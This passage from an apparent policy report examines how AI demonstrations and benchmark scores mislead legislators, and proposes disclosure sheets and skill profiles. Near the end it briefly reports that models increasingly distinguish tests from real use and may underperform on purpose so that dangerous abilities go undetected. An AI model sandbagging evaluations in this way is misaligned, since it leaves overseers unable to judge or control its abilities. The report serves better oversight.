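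The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The department permanently lifted the threatened manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to correct its marketing, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) gives 90 days before the sales suspension would start. Tesla dropped the disputed marketing by February 2026 and avoided the suspension, but buyers still had no right to know how often a driver has to take over.

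In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a six-minute video that misled people about how the company had used the model. The video appeared to show a spoken conversation in which Gemini responded as a person drew, hid objects and made gestures. When the person's hand formed a fist, a flat palm and two fingers, a voice immediately named the game as rock, paper, scissors.

A note under the video disclosed that Google had cut delays and shortened answers. Google later confirmed to journalists that its staff had given the model still images and typed prompts. Its technical post showed that, for the hand game, staff had put the three pictures together and added a hint that it was a game. The model's answers were real, but a person had chosen the moments and asked the right question. Google said it had made the video to inspire developers, a defence much like Tesla's. No court or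 government agency is known to have ruled on the video.

### Recent cases against false AI claims

The FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, have since acted against several smaller companies.

| Case | What the company claimed | What the agency said was wrong | What the order required |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay (FTC, 2025) | Its "robot lawyer" could replace human lawyers | The company had not tested it against lawyers' work | Pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, have evidence before claiming to match a professional |
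| Workado (FTC, 2025) | Its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Independent tests found 53% on general text | Notify customers, have reliable evidence for any such claim |
| Presto Automation (SEC, 2025) | Its drive-through system removed the need for human order-takers | People had to help with most orders | Stop breaking securities law, with no fine |

Workado's case is the most relevant to uneven capabilities. According to the FTC, the company had tuned its detector on academic writing and then sold it for text of every kind. An accuracy of 53% is barely better than tossing a coin if half the texts are human and half are AI. Presto's case was about human help, as was a criminal case that federal prosecutors brought in April 2025 against the founder of Nate, a shopping app. They alleged that he had raised over $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases,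 when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

These orders require companies to have evidence for their claims, but not to disclose the success rate on a task they only demonstrate.

### Why the rules rarely reach a briefing

The FTC has authority over deceptive practices in commerce, so it can act if a company shows legislators a deceptive video and also posts it on its website. A private briefing where nobody is selling anything is much harder for the FTC to reach, and the Constitution protects the right to petition the government. In 1961 the Supreme Court refused to apply antitrust law to a railroad lobbying campaign even though the railroads had used deceptive publicity. Federal lobbyists have to report their clients, issues and income, but not what they show members of Congress.

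The main law against lying to the government, section 1001 of the federal criminal code, makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement or to conceal a material fact by a trick. It covers almost any official matter before the executive branch. In Congress, it covers only administrative matters, such as purchases and documents that a law or rule requires people to submit, and investigations or reviews that a committee carries out under its authority. False testimony under oath can also be perjury.

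It is unclear whether the May 2026 demonstration of Claude Mythos Preview fell under this law. CyberScoop described it as part of a series of briefings and hearings in which the House Homeland Security Committee was looking into the model. A prosecutor could call that a review, but the defence could dispute this on the grounds that the demonstration was an informal briefing. There is no sign that Anthropic told the committee anything false.

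Even if the law applied, a presenter could probably show only the best attempt without breaking it. In 2008 a federal appeals court overturned a former official's convictions for concealment under section 1001 because he had no clear legal duty to disclose the facts. A presenter who doesn't mention nine failures would usually have no such duty either. Members should ask about failures, because a presenter who falsely said there had been none would be at much greater legal risk.

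### What leaving out failures does to the evidence

If a system succeeds in 30% of attempts, ten tries will produce at least one success 97% of the time, so the presenter can almost always film one. A system that succeeds in 90% of attempts could produce the same film, so a viewer has almost no reason to think the film shows the better system.

The table compares three ways of reporting. The last column gives the odds someone should assign after each report if they at first considered the two systems equally likely.

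| What the audience learns | Chance with a 30% system | Chance with a 90% system | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was at least one success in up to ten tries | 97% | Almost 100% | About even |
| The first and only attempt succeeded | 30% | 90% | 3 to 1 for the 90% system |
| Exactly three of ten attempts succeeded | 27% | 0.0009% | About 30,000 to 1 for the 30% system |

The first and last rows could describe the same ten attempts. If the presenter shows only the best attempt, the audience learns almost nothing about reliability, but adding a sentence that gives the count would practically rule out the better system.

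Ten attempts still leave a lot of doubt about the exact success rate. By a common statistical method, three successes in ten give a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 60%. (A more cautious method gives the 7% to 65% mentioned earlier for Mythos Preview.) Thirty successes in 100 attempts would narrow the interval to about 22% to 40%. One live success is much weaker evidence than either, even if it really was the first attempt.

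Presenters can also select tasks. A team might try twenty tasks in private, drop the seventeen that the system fails, and demonstrate one of the other three. The team could truthfully report that the system succeeded on every attempt at that task, but the audience would still overestimate the system if nobody mentioned the seventeen failures.

### A known number of attempts

OpenAI's mathematics releases in 2026 show why it matters to know how many tasks a company tried. By 1 August, the company had published solutions to ten long-standing problems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that day that there was "no news" on how many other problems the company had tried and failed to solve. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), later passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500, which would mean a 2% success rate.

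The cost was also unclear. Willison understood that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but the company's sentence, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, could also mean less than $2,000 for all ten. If the rumour was right and every attempt cost $2,000, OpenAI spent about $1 million in total, or $100,000 per solution.

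In October OpenAI published 722 papers with results on 372 problems and reported that it had given the model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore produced results on 9.3% of the problems it tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks the results down further. About 63% of the 372 were full solutions, or 5.9% of all the problems tried, and another 27% solved special cases. Complete proofs that a computer can check accompanied 42% of the 372, or 3.9% of the problems tried. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

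The failures do not make the proofs less correct. A mathematician with another open problem can still use the 9.3% rate to judge roughly what to expect from the model, provided that the problem resembles those OpenAI chose. That condition matters because the rate depends on how hard the problems are. Leech and colleagues compare the 9.3% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the later model was not necessarily worse, since its problems may have been harder.

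OpenAI also disclosed some of the human help and the computing time. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most results came from one prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing time for a result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive kind of reasoning. If the failed attempts used as much, the model needed about 32 hours of computing for each problem it got a result on.

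The disclosure still had gaps. OpenAI released the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results. The most celebrated result, which narrowed down where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, had not come from the standard procedure. Anyone who assumed the three-hour average applied to that result would have badly misjudged what it took to produce.

In February 2026, outside mathematicians set ten research problems for a contest called First Proof, so OpenAI could not select the problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contains its model's attempts at all ten, so although the sample is small, readers know about every problem in it. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five attempts were probably correct, that experts had found a mistake in one OpenAI had been confident about, and that researchers had sometimes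 prompted the model to clarify its reasoning. Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven of ten problems in a second set in June.

### A one-page disclosure sheet

A presenter could answer the most important questions about a demonstration on one page. The sheet below has eight entries, and the last column lists what is publicly known about each for the Mythos briefing. Anthropic may have told the members more at the briefing.

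| Entry | What the presenter writes | Anthropic's briefing, 13 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | All tries at this task since the team chose it, including rehearsals, and the number that succeeded | Not public |
| Selection | Who chose the task, and which other tasks the team tried and dropped | Anthropic chose it. Other tasks: not public |
| Human help | Instructions, tools and access given to the system, and any steps a person did | Staff told the model to find a flaw and withdraw money. The rest: not public |
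| Setting | Live or recorded, real or simulated, and whether anyone was defending the target | Live. Type of bank and any defenders: not public |
| Safeguards | Which protections against misuse were on, and who can use this version | Selected organisations had the model. Protections during the briefing: not public |
| Cost | Computing, staff time and elapsed time, including failed attempts | Not public |
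| Nearest failed task | The most similar task that the system failed or did unreliably | Not public from Anthropic. In April it failed to finish a British test on a simulated industrial network |
| Independent tests | Results from outside testers, with the number of attempts | The UK's AI Security Institute: 3 complete takeovers in 10 attempts on an undefended simulated company network |

The two entries with useful public figures depend on the British institute's tests. Anthropic could have supplied nearly all the rest from its own records. Developers already report some similar facts in system cards, the documents they publish when they release a model. But a system card describes the model's tests in general, not a particular demonstration to a committee.

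The entry on setting would have resolved the biggest uncertainty about this briefing, whether the bank was real. Representative Lou Correa said Anthropic had demonstrated "how to break into my bank account", according to a news report that the blogger slowaroundthesun (2026) reposted in *new era of cyber threats*. He could have meant a real theft, a simulated one or an explanation of the method. His colleagues would have known which if Anthropic had provided one line, such as "simulated bank running real software, no defenders".

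The nearest failed task is the least familiar entry and probably the best protection against assuming that one skill implies another, because the presenter has to name a limit that a non-expert would not guess. For a robot that can unscrew a light bulb, the presenter might write that it usually fails to screw one in. For GPT-4's bar exam result, OpenAI could have listed the low scores on English and programming tests that it published later in the same report.

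The sheet should also accompany demonstrations of failure. Someone who shows legislators a chatbot miscounting letters should give the number of attempts, the model and whether it was allowed to reason or use tools. Otherwise the audience cannot tell a common fault from the worst of fifty answers.

Congress could collect the sheets without creating a new agency. The House already requires witnesses from outside government to disclose certain federal contracts and other interests before they testify. It could add the sheet to that rule and extend the rule to briefings. Knowingly making a false entry would then probably be a crime, because section 1001 covers documents that a rule requires people to submit to Congress. Until then, a committee chair could make the sheet a condition of the invitation.

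### Would it be ignored, gamed or too revealing?

People will probably ignore the sheet. In 1954 IBM disclosed how the Georgetown linguists had prepared their sentences, and newspapers still predicted general translation within a few years. Google's note about shortened delays did not stop viewers from believing they had watched a conversation. A member who has just seen a bank account emptied may not care about the sheet.

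Presenters can state the number of attempts and the setting aloud before they begin, which makes these facts harder to miss. Baroness Stowell did something similar when she explained Ai-Da's status to the House of Lords committee. The sheet would also help people who weren't in the room, such as reporters and the senior members who missed the Mythos briefing. A dated sheet that named the model could have shown a reporter that the kidnapping plan came from a different session. Nobody appears to have tested whether a sheet like this improves legislators' judgement, so a committee that adopts it should start with a trial.

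Gaming the disclosures is a more serious problem. A team could practise for a week, change one word of the prompt and count the next try as the first attempt. It could also list a far harder problem as the nearest failed task. Medical researchers had a similar freedom when they could measure several outcomes and emphasise the best one. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large government-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Other changes in medicine may account for some of the drop, but the comparison suggests that public commitments make it harder to select favourable results.

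A committee could apply the same idea by asking the presenter for a list of twenty tasks, with expected success rates, a week before the session. Its staff would pick three at random for the live demonstration. If the presenter claims a 90% success rate for every task but the true rate is 30%, the system has less than a 3% chance of succeeding at all three (0.3³), compared with 73% if the claim is true. Three tasks are too few to measure a success rate precisely, but they would make gross exaggeration risky. A company could still list only tasks its system does well, so members should also bring some of their own, as they did when they questioned the unprotected models in April.

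Most of the entries are counts and conditions, which seldom need to be secret. Reporting that a model succeeded in three of ten attempts does not help anyone break into a bank, and the British institute publishes such figures about hacking models without publishing the attacks. Some details need protection, such as the name of a bank whose software still has the flaw. A company may also reasonably hesitate to tell competitors what its model costs to run or where it fails. It can mark an entry "withheld" and give the reason, so that the audience at least knows what it has not been told.

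Members can see sensitive entries in a classified session. Axios reported in April that Anthropic and OpenAI had already given committee staff separate classified briefings, and after the May demonstration the committee's Democrats asked for one too. Secrecy can also make exaggeration harder to correct, as a dispute over a test of Mythos on classified government systems shows. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, told a hearing in June that "this tool broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours instead of weeks. An unnamed official then told the Associated Press, without revealing any of the vulnerabilities, that Mythos had identified some within hours but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) includes both accounts.

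## How evaluation reports can show an uneven skill profile

A disclosure sheet describes one demonstration. A legislator who wants to know what else a system can do needs its skill profile, which lists measured results by type of task. Developers and journalists more often quote a single score, which can hide the unevenness that makes demonstrations misleading.

### Two models with the same average

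Suppose testers score two models on five skills. Model A gets 90, 90, 90, 10 and 20, and Model B gets 60 on each, so both average 60. The models differ in their weakest score and in their standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average. The last two rows of the table treat each score as a percentage chance of success and assume the skills are independent.

| | Model A | Model B |
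|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60 | 60 |
| Standard deviation | about 37 | 0 |
| Weakest score | 10 | 60 |
| Chance of finishing a job that needs the first three skills | 73% | 22% |
| Chance of finishing a job that needs all five | 1.5% | 8% |

Model A is more than three times as likely as Model B to finish the first job, and Model B is more than five times as likely as Model A to finish the second. Someone who saw only the averages would miss this and think the models were interchangeable. A buyer who instead chose by each model's weakest score would reject Model A even for the work it does best.

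A model can also be uneven within a single skill. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measures how results change when testers reword a question, and finds that models with nearly equal scores can differ in reliability. For example, one model might answer the same 60% of questions correctly however they are worded, while another might answer each question correctly in only 60% of its wordings. Both would score about 60% on a test that used one wording per question, but users would find it much harder to learn when to trust the second model.

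### A jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a standard way to measure unevenness. They work at Google DeepMind, and this Altman is Dan Altman, not the head of OpenAI. Their first step is to choose what the profile should list, and they compare three frameworks:

- **Cognitive abilities**, such as memory and reasoning. Ten to twenty categories fit easily into a short report, but it is unclear how well these scores predict useful work.
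- **Practical skills**, such as writing and programming. Users can understand these more easily, but the lists are long. One American list has 232 work activities and a European one has about 14,000 skills.
- **Deployed impacts**, meaning the tasks people actually use AI for and their economic value. This is relevant to policymakers, but it records changes only after they have happened.

For most legislators, a dozen or so practical skills would probably be the most useful choice.

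The next step is to compare the model with people on each task, using

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the standard deviation of human scores. A z of 1 therefore means one standard deviation better than the average person in the comparison group. The researchers suggest limiting z to between −3 and 3, so that one vastly superhuman skill does not swamp the others. They work through two tasks, a mathematics contest called AIME and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

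| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z-scores. With only two tasks, it is half the difference between the two z-scores, which is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model was better on average and less uneven.

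These figures only illustrate the method, and the index depends heavily on the comparison group. The people who take AIME have already done well in an earlier contest. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise their indices to about 2.0 and 1.3. The limit can also hide growing unevenness. If a model already at 3 in mathematics keeps improving there while its visual skill improves a little, the index will fall even if the real gap has widened.

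A low index is not necessarily good either, because a system that was equally bad at everything would score 0. Morris and colleagues give an example in which the profile matters more than any index. One model is persuasive but gets facts wrong, while another is good at hacking and has safeguards that users can easily get around. The two could have the same index but would call for different precautions.

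Morris and colleagues distinguish the unevenness developers measure from the unevenness users experience. People who write poor prompts may run into weaknesses that skilled testers never see, and a benchmark may leave out tasks people care about. A large difference between the two would suggest that the product is hard to use or that the tests are unrepresentative. Measuring this difference would help with the central problem in Gans's model, which is that users cannot see where an AI is reliable.

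### Profiles by human ability and by difficulty

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests of human intelligence to ten domains and gives each equal weight.

| Domain, out of 10 points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
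| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total, out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, but three domains did not improve. The researchers recommend publishing the whole profile, because a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to store anything in long-term memory. They also warn that developers can use a strength to hide a weakness, for example by giving a model a huge amount of text to read at once because it cannot remember earlier sessions. A presenter can easily do this in a demonstration, and the audience may not notice that the model would have forgotten everything by the next day.

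The researchers acknowledge that equal weights are a choice. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) doubts that a system that cannot retain new information should earn points towards general intelligence for speed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that people who adapt human tests to AI should disclose how they chose the tests and weights.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to fix the total instead. One of his tools is the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, so a weak score does more damage than it would to an ordinary average. For the two invented models, it gives 43 for Model A and 60 for Model B. Fourati's final measure averages over a range of such rules, some milder and some harsher. It puts GPT-4 at 7% and GPT-5 at 24%, compared with ordinary averages of 27% and 58%. (His GPT-5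 average is one point above the published total.)

This approach penalises weakness, but its result depends partly on an arbitrary choice. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of the full score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using a hundredth instead would give about 39%. GPT-5's answers are the same in both cases, which is a good reason to publish the ten separate scores.

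In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate the questions as well as the models. Their method, ADeLe, has 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more, for demands such as logical reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks on every scale, and 15 models then answered them. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

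Anyone can then compare a model's abilities with the demands of a new task. In the researchers' example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and its strength on the third scale doesn't make up for that.

ADeLe is also useful for checking what benchmarks measure. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another because the tests differ so much in difficulty. This explains some of the contradictory headlines about whether AI can reason. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with those they did measure by its criteria, and found no overlap for nine of them. The team has an interest in showing that other tests are poor, but its scales and ratings are open for others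 to check.

Microsoft also says that ADeLe predicts success or failure on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the model succeeds. OpenAI's o1 got 84% of the questions right, so always predicting success for o1 would be just as accurate. A better measure is how often ADeLe gives a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. For GPT-4o on unfamiliar tasks, this was about 85%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the predictions are useful but far from certain.

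The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, takes a simpler approach in which its experts assign AI systems to levels on scales of human ability. The ADeLe Team considers this less rigorous than calculating abilities from test results, but accepts that it may suit policymakers.

| Method | What the profile lists | What a figure means | Main problem for a non-expert |
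|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Any chosen set of tasks | Distance from the human average | It depends on which people testers choose |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains | Points earned on human-style tests | The link to real jobs is unclear |
| Zhou and colleagues | 18 abilities and other demands | Difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time | An ability of 4 sounds like mastery of level 4 |
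| OECD | Human abilities | A level assigned by experts | It rests on judgement more than measurement |

A buyer with a particular job in mind needs an evaluation specific to that job. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes how to build a separate profile for each application, although its measurements are preliminary. A hospital considering Watson for Oncology would have learned more from a profile of the system's performance on different cancers than from any general ranking.

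### Matching the claim to the test

Legislators rarely decide how testers report results, but they can check whether a claim follows from them. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, suggest asking:

1. What exactly is someone claiming?
2. What did they actually test?
3. Do the two match?

To answer the last question, they recommend checking five kinds of validity. Content validity is whether the test covers all the relevant cases, and criterion validity is whether its results agree with an established measure. Construct validity is whether the test measures the intended ability. External validity is whether the results hold in other settings, and consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the results.

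The brief's main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates answer only about 65% of them correctly. The brief considers three claims someone might make about a model with a high score.

| Claim | Does GPQA support it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three sciences | Mostly | Clear guidance on interpreting the score |
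| It can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | Only partly | Questions in medicine and engineering, and questions without answer options |
| It has general graduate-level reasoning ability | Largely not | Other kinds of reasoning, tasks outside science, comparison with established tests |

Each row pairs the same score with a different claim. The researchers describe their ratings as subjective, so others might rate the claims differently, but the table shows how a truthful result can become misleading when someone describes it more broadly. Describing GPT-4's bar exam pass as an ability to do "complex legal tasks" was this kind of stretch. OpenAI's percentile for the exam also had a separate error.

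A claim that a test doesn't support may still be true. The brief warns against concluding from an AI's performance on International Mathematical Olympiad problems that it has the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. That was sound advice in September 2025, but about a year later models had solved famous open problems. A legislator who took the advice to mean that models lacked such reasoning would have badly underestimated them.

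The three questions also apply to evidence that AI is bad at something. Turobov (2025), in *AI’s perfect scores won’t fix imperfect politics*, argues that high benchmark scores may lead officials to think AI is ready for sensitive political work. As evidence, he describes asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge Britain's compensation scheme for people given infected blood. The model recommended sending the regulations back for revision, with timelines and a budget, which Turobov considered outside the range of sensible political decisions. His general warning is reasonable, but his evidence is closer to a demonstration of failure than to a measurement of political judgement, because he reports one answer from one model about one scheme and doesn't compare it with officials' answers.

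### One model with two scores

Test conditions can change a result as much as a new model does. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes GPT-6.2 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. The model scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In the standard setup, only the notes a model writes carry over from one step to the next. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

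OpenAI found in July that memory made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official setup at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also discarded the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that using the same setup without company-specific settings makes comparisons fair.

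A standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, and the adapted one is closer to how people use OpenAI's products. ARC Prize now reports both and labels each. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapted one. A report that gave only the model's name and one figure could therefore have used any of twelve results, from 17.5% to 99.9%.

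OpenAI chose the highest score, 99.9%, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the company declared the start of the AGI era based on it. The score was genuine, but it did not support that claim. ARC Prize had said from the start that a near-perfect result would not prove AGI, because its games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals.

The percentages depend both on which games a model solves and on how few moves it needs compared with people, so even a reader who knows the setup could mistake them for the share of games solved. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. Both can be true, since a person may solve a game inefficiently or fail one that somebody else solves. Explaining the scale in one sentence would prevent a lot of confusion.

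### What developers have to publish

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each model they release, listing facts such as its languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law focuses on disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer could comply without disclosing that its model is bad at finding errors in a contract, for example.

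The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring developers to disclose weaknesses. Developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. But the Act doesn't require developers to give this information to the public.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Those who sign the code's safety chapter send regulators a detailed report on each model that could pose large-scale risks. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce those risks, and they can leave out sensitive details. As Salaudeen and colleagues point out, the Act also uses benchmark results to classify models by risk, so a misinterpreted score could affect a developer's legal duties.

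Testing under the June 2026 US executive order is voluntary. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported in July that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring what the models can do. Officials with clearance may learn a lot from it, but most buyers and members of the public will not see the results.

None of these rules requires a public, plain-language profile of what a model does well and badly. They focus on severe dangers, which is a sensible priority, but many decisions about AI concern ordinary work. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest adding a modest requirement that developers state which claims their tests support, and why, before anyone uses an AI system in a critical field such as health care.

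Developers' own documents have a similar emphasis. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company will manage risks, while system cards report results for individual models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's November system card, and most of its headings follow the card's sections on biological, cyber and self-improvement threats and on safeguards. That arrangement suits a safety specialist better than a legislator who wants to know which kinds of office work the model can do.

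### A profile in plain language

Published results are already enough for a rough profile of GPT-6.2 Astra. The profile below combines the ARC-AGI-3 scores with results from tests by the British AI Security Institute, Artificial Analysis, XDOF and Epoch AI, and gives no overall score.

| Kind of task | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over a well-secured company network | 12 of 12 attempts | No active defenders, safeguards off, access to the network at the start |
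| Learning unfamiliar video games | 100% or 70.3%, scored partly on efficiency | Higher score with memory features, lower with the standard setup |
| Controlling a simulated humanoid robot | 30 of 30 attempts at three tasks, 31 of 70 at seven others | Five practice attempts per task, no real objects |
| Controlling a real two-armed robot | 41% on average | Thirty attempts at each of sixteen tasks |
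| A research organisation's everyday work | Below the standard for its employees | One organisation's tasks and judgement |

A reader can quickly see that the model is much better at breaking into an undefended network than at handling objects. The listed conditions make clear that the first row does not show that the model could rob any bank. The percentages are not comparable across rows because the tasks differ in difficulty, so a bar chart of them would be misleading. A developer could add human results for each task. It could also list common uses that nobody has tested, since readers may otherwise assume the model can do them.

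### What a profile cannot show

Even a good skill profile can mislead once its tests become too easy. A saturated benchmark can't show further improvement, so the profile looks more even than it is. Axios quotes a Stanford report that found tests meant to be hard for years saturated within months. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that its AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells security testing, so it has an interest in this claim, but the British institute also had to build harder ranges after Mythos Preview.

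A low score may reflect weak elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from a test of exploiting memory flaws in software. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of them. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. A profile based on the first result would have listed one of the model's strengths as a weakness.

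Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can prove that an AI has an ability but never that it lacks one. This is right, but a model's failure can still be useful evidence if the testers tried hard enough. Suppose they initially think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If their methods would reveal the ability 90% of the time if the model has it, a failure lowers that chance to about 9%. If their methods would reveal it only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 41%. A report should therefore describe the testers' effort beside every low score, especially where the missing ability would be dangerous.

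That calculation assumes the model performs as well as it can on the test. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. If a model underperforms when tested, repeating the same test might produce the same misleading failure each time.

Profiles also go out of date quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one standard deviation below the human average on the visual puzzles, but its successor was half a standard deviation above. A buyer who relied on the old profile would have avoided the new model for a weakness it no longer had. The ADeLe Team admits that it developed the first version of its method in March 2025, before the release of much more powerful models and agents. Each profile should name the exact model version and the test date, and developers should replace it when the model or its tools change.

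As far as is known, no one has tried these formats on legislators or other non-experts. Zhou and colleagues had five people rate questions using their scales, and the five mostly agreed. That shows people can use the scales, but not that a profile improves anyone's decisions. Morris and colleagues accept that information about jaggedness might confuse users and call for urgent research on how to present it.

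A trial could randomly assign congressional staff to receive a single score, a skill profile, or a skill profile with test conditions, then compare how accurately each group predicts the AI system's performance on other tasks. If staff who received profiles predicted no better than those who received a single score, publishing more profiles of that kind would not help.
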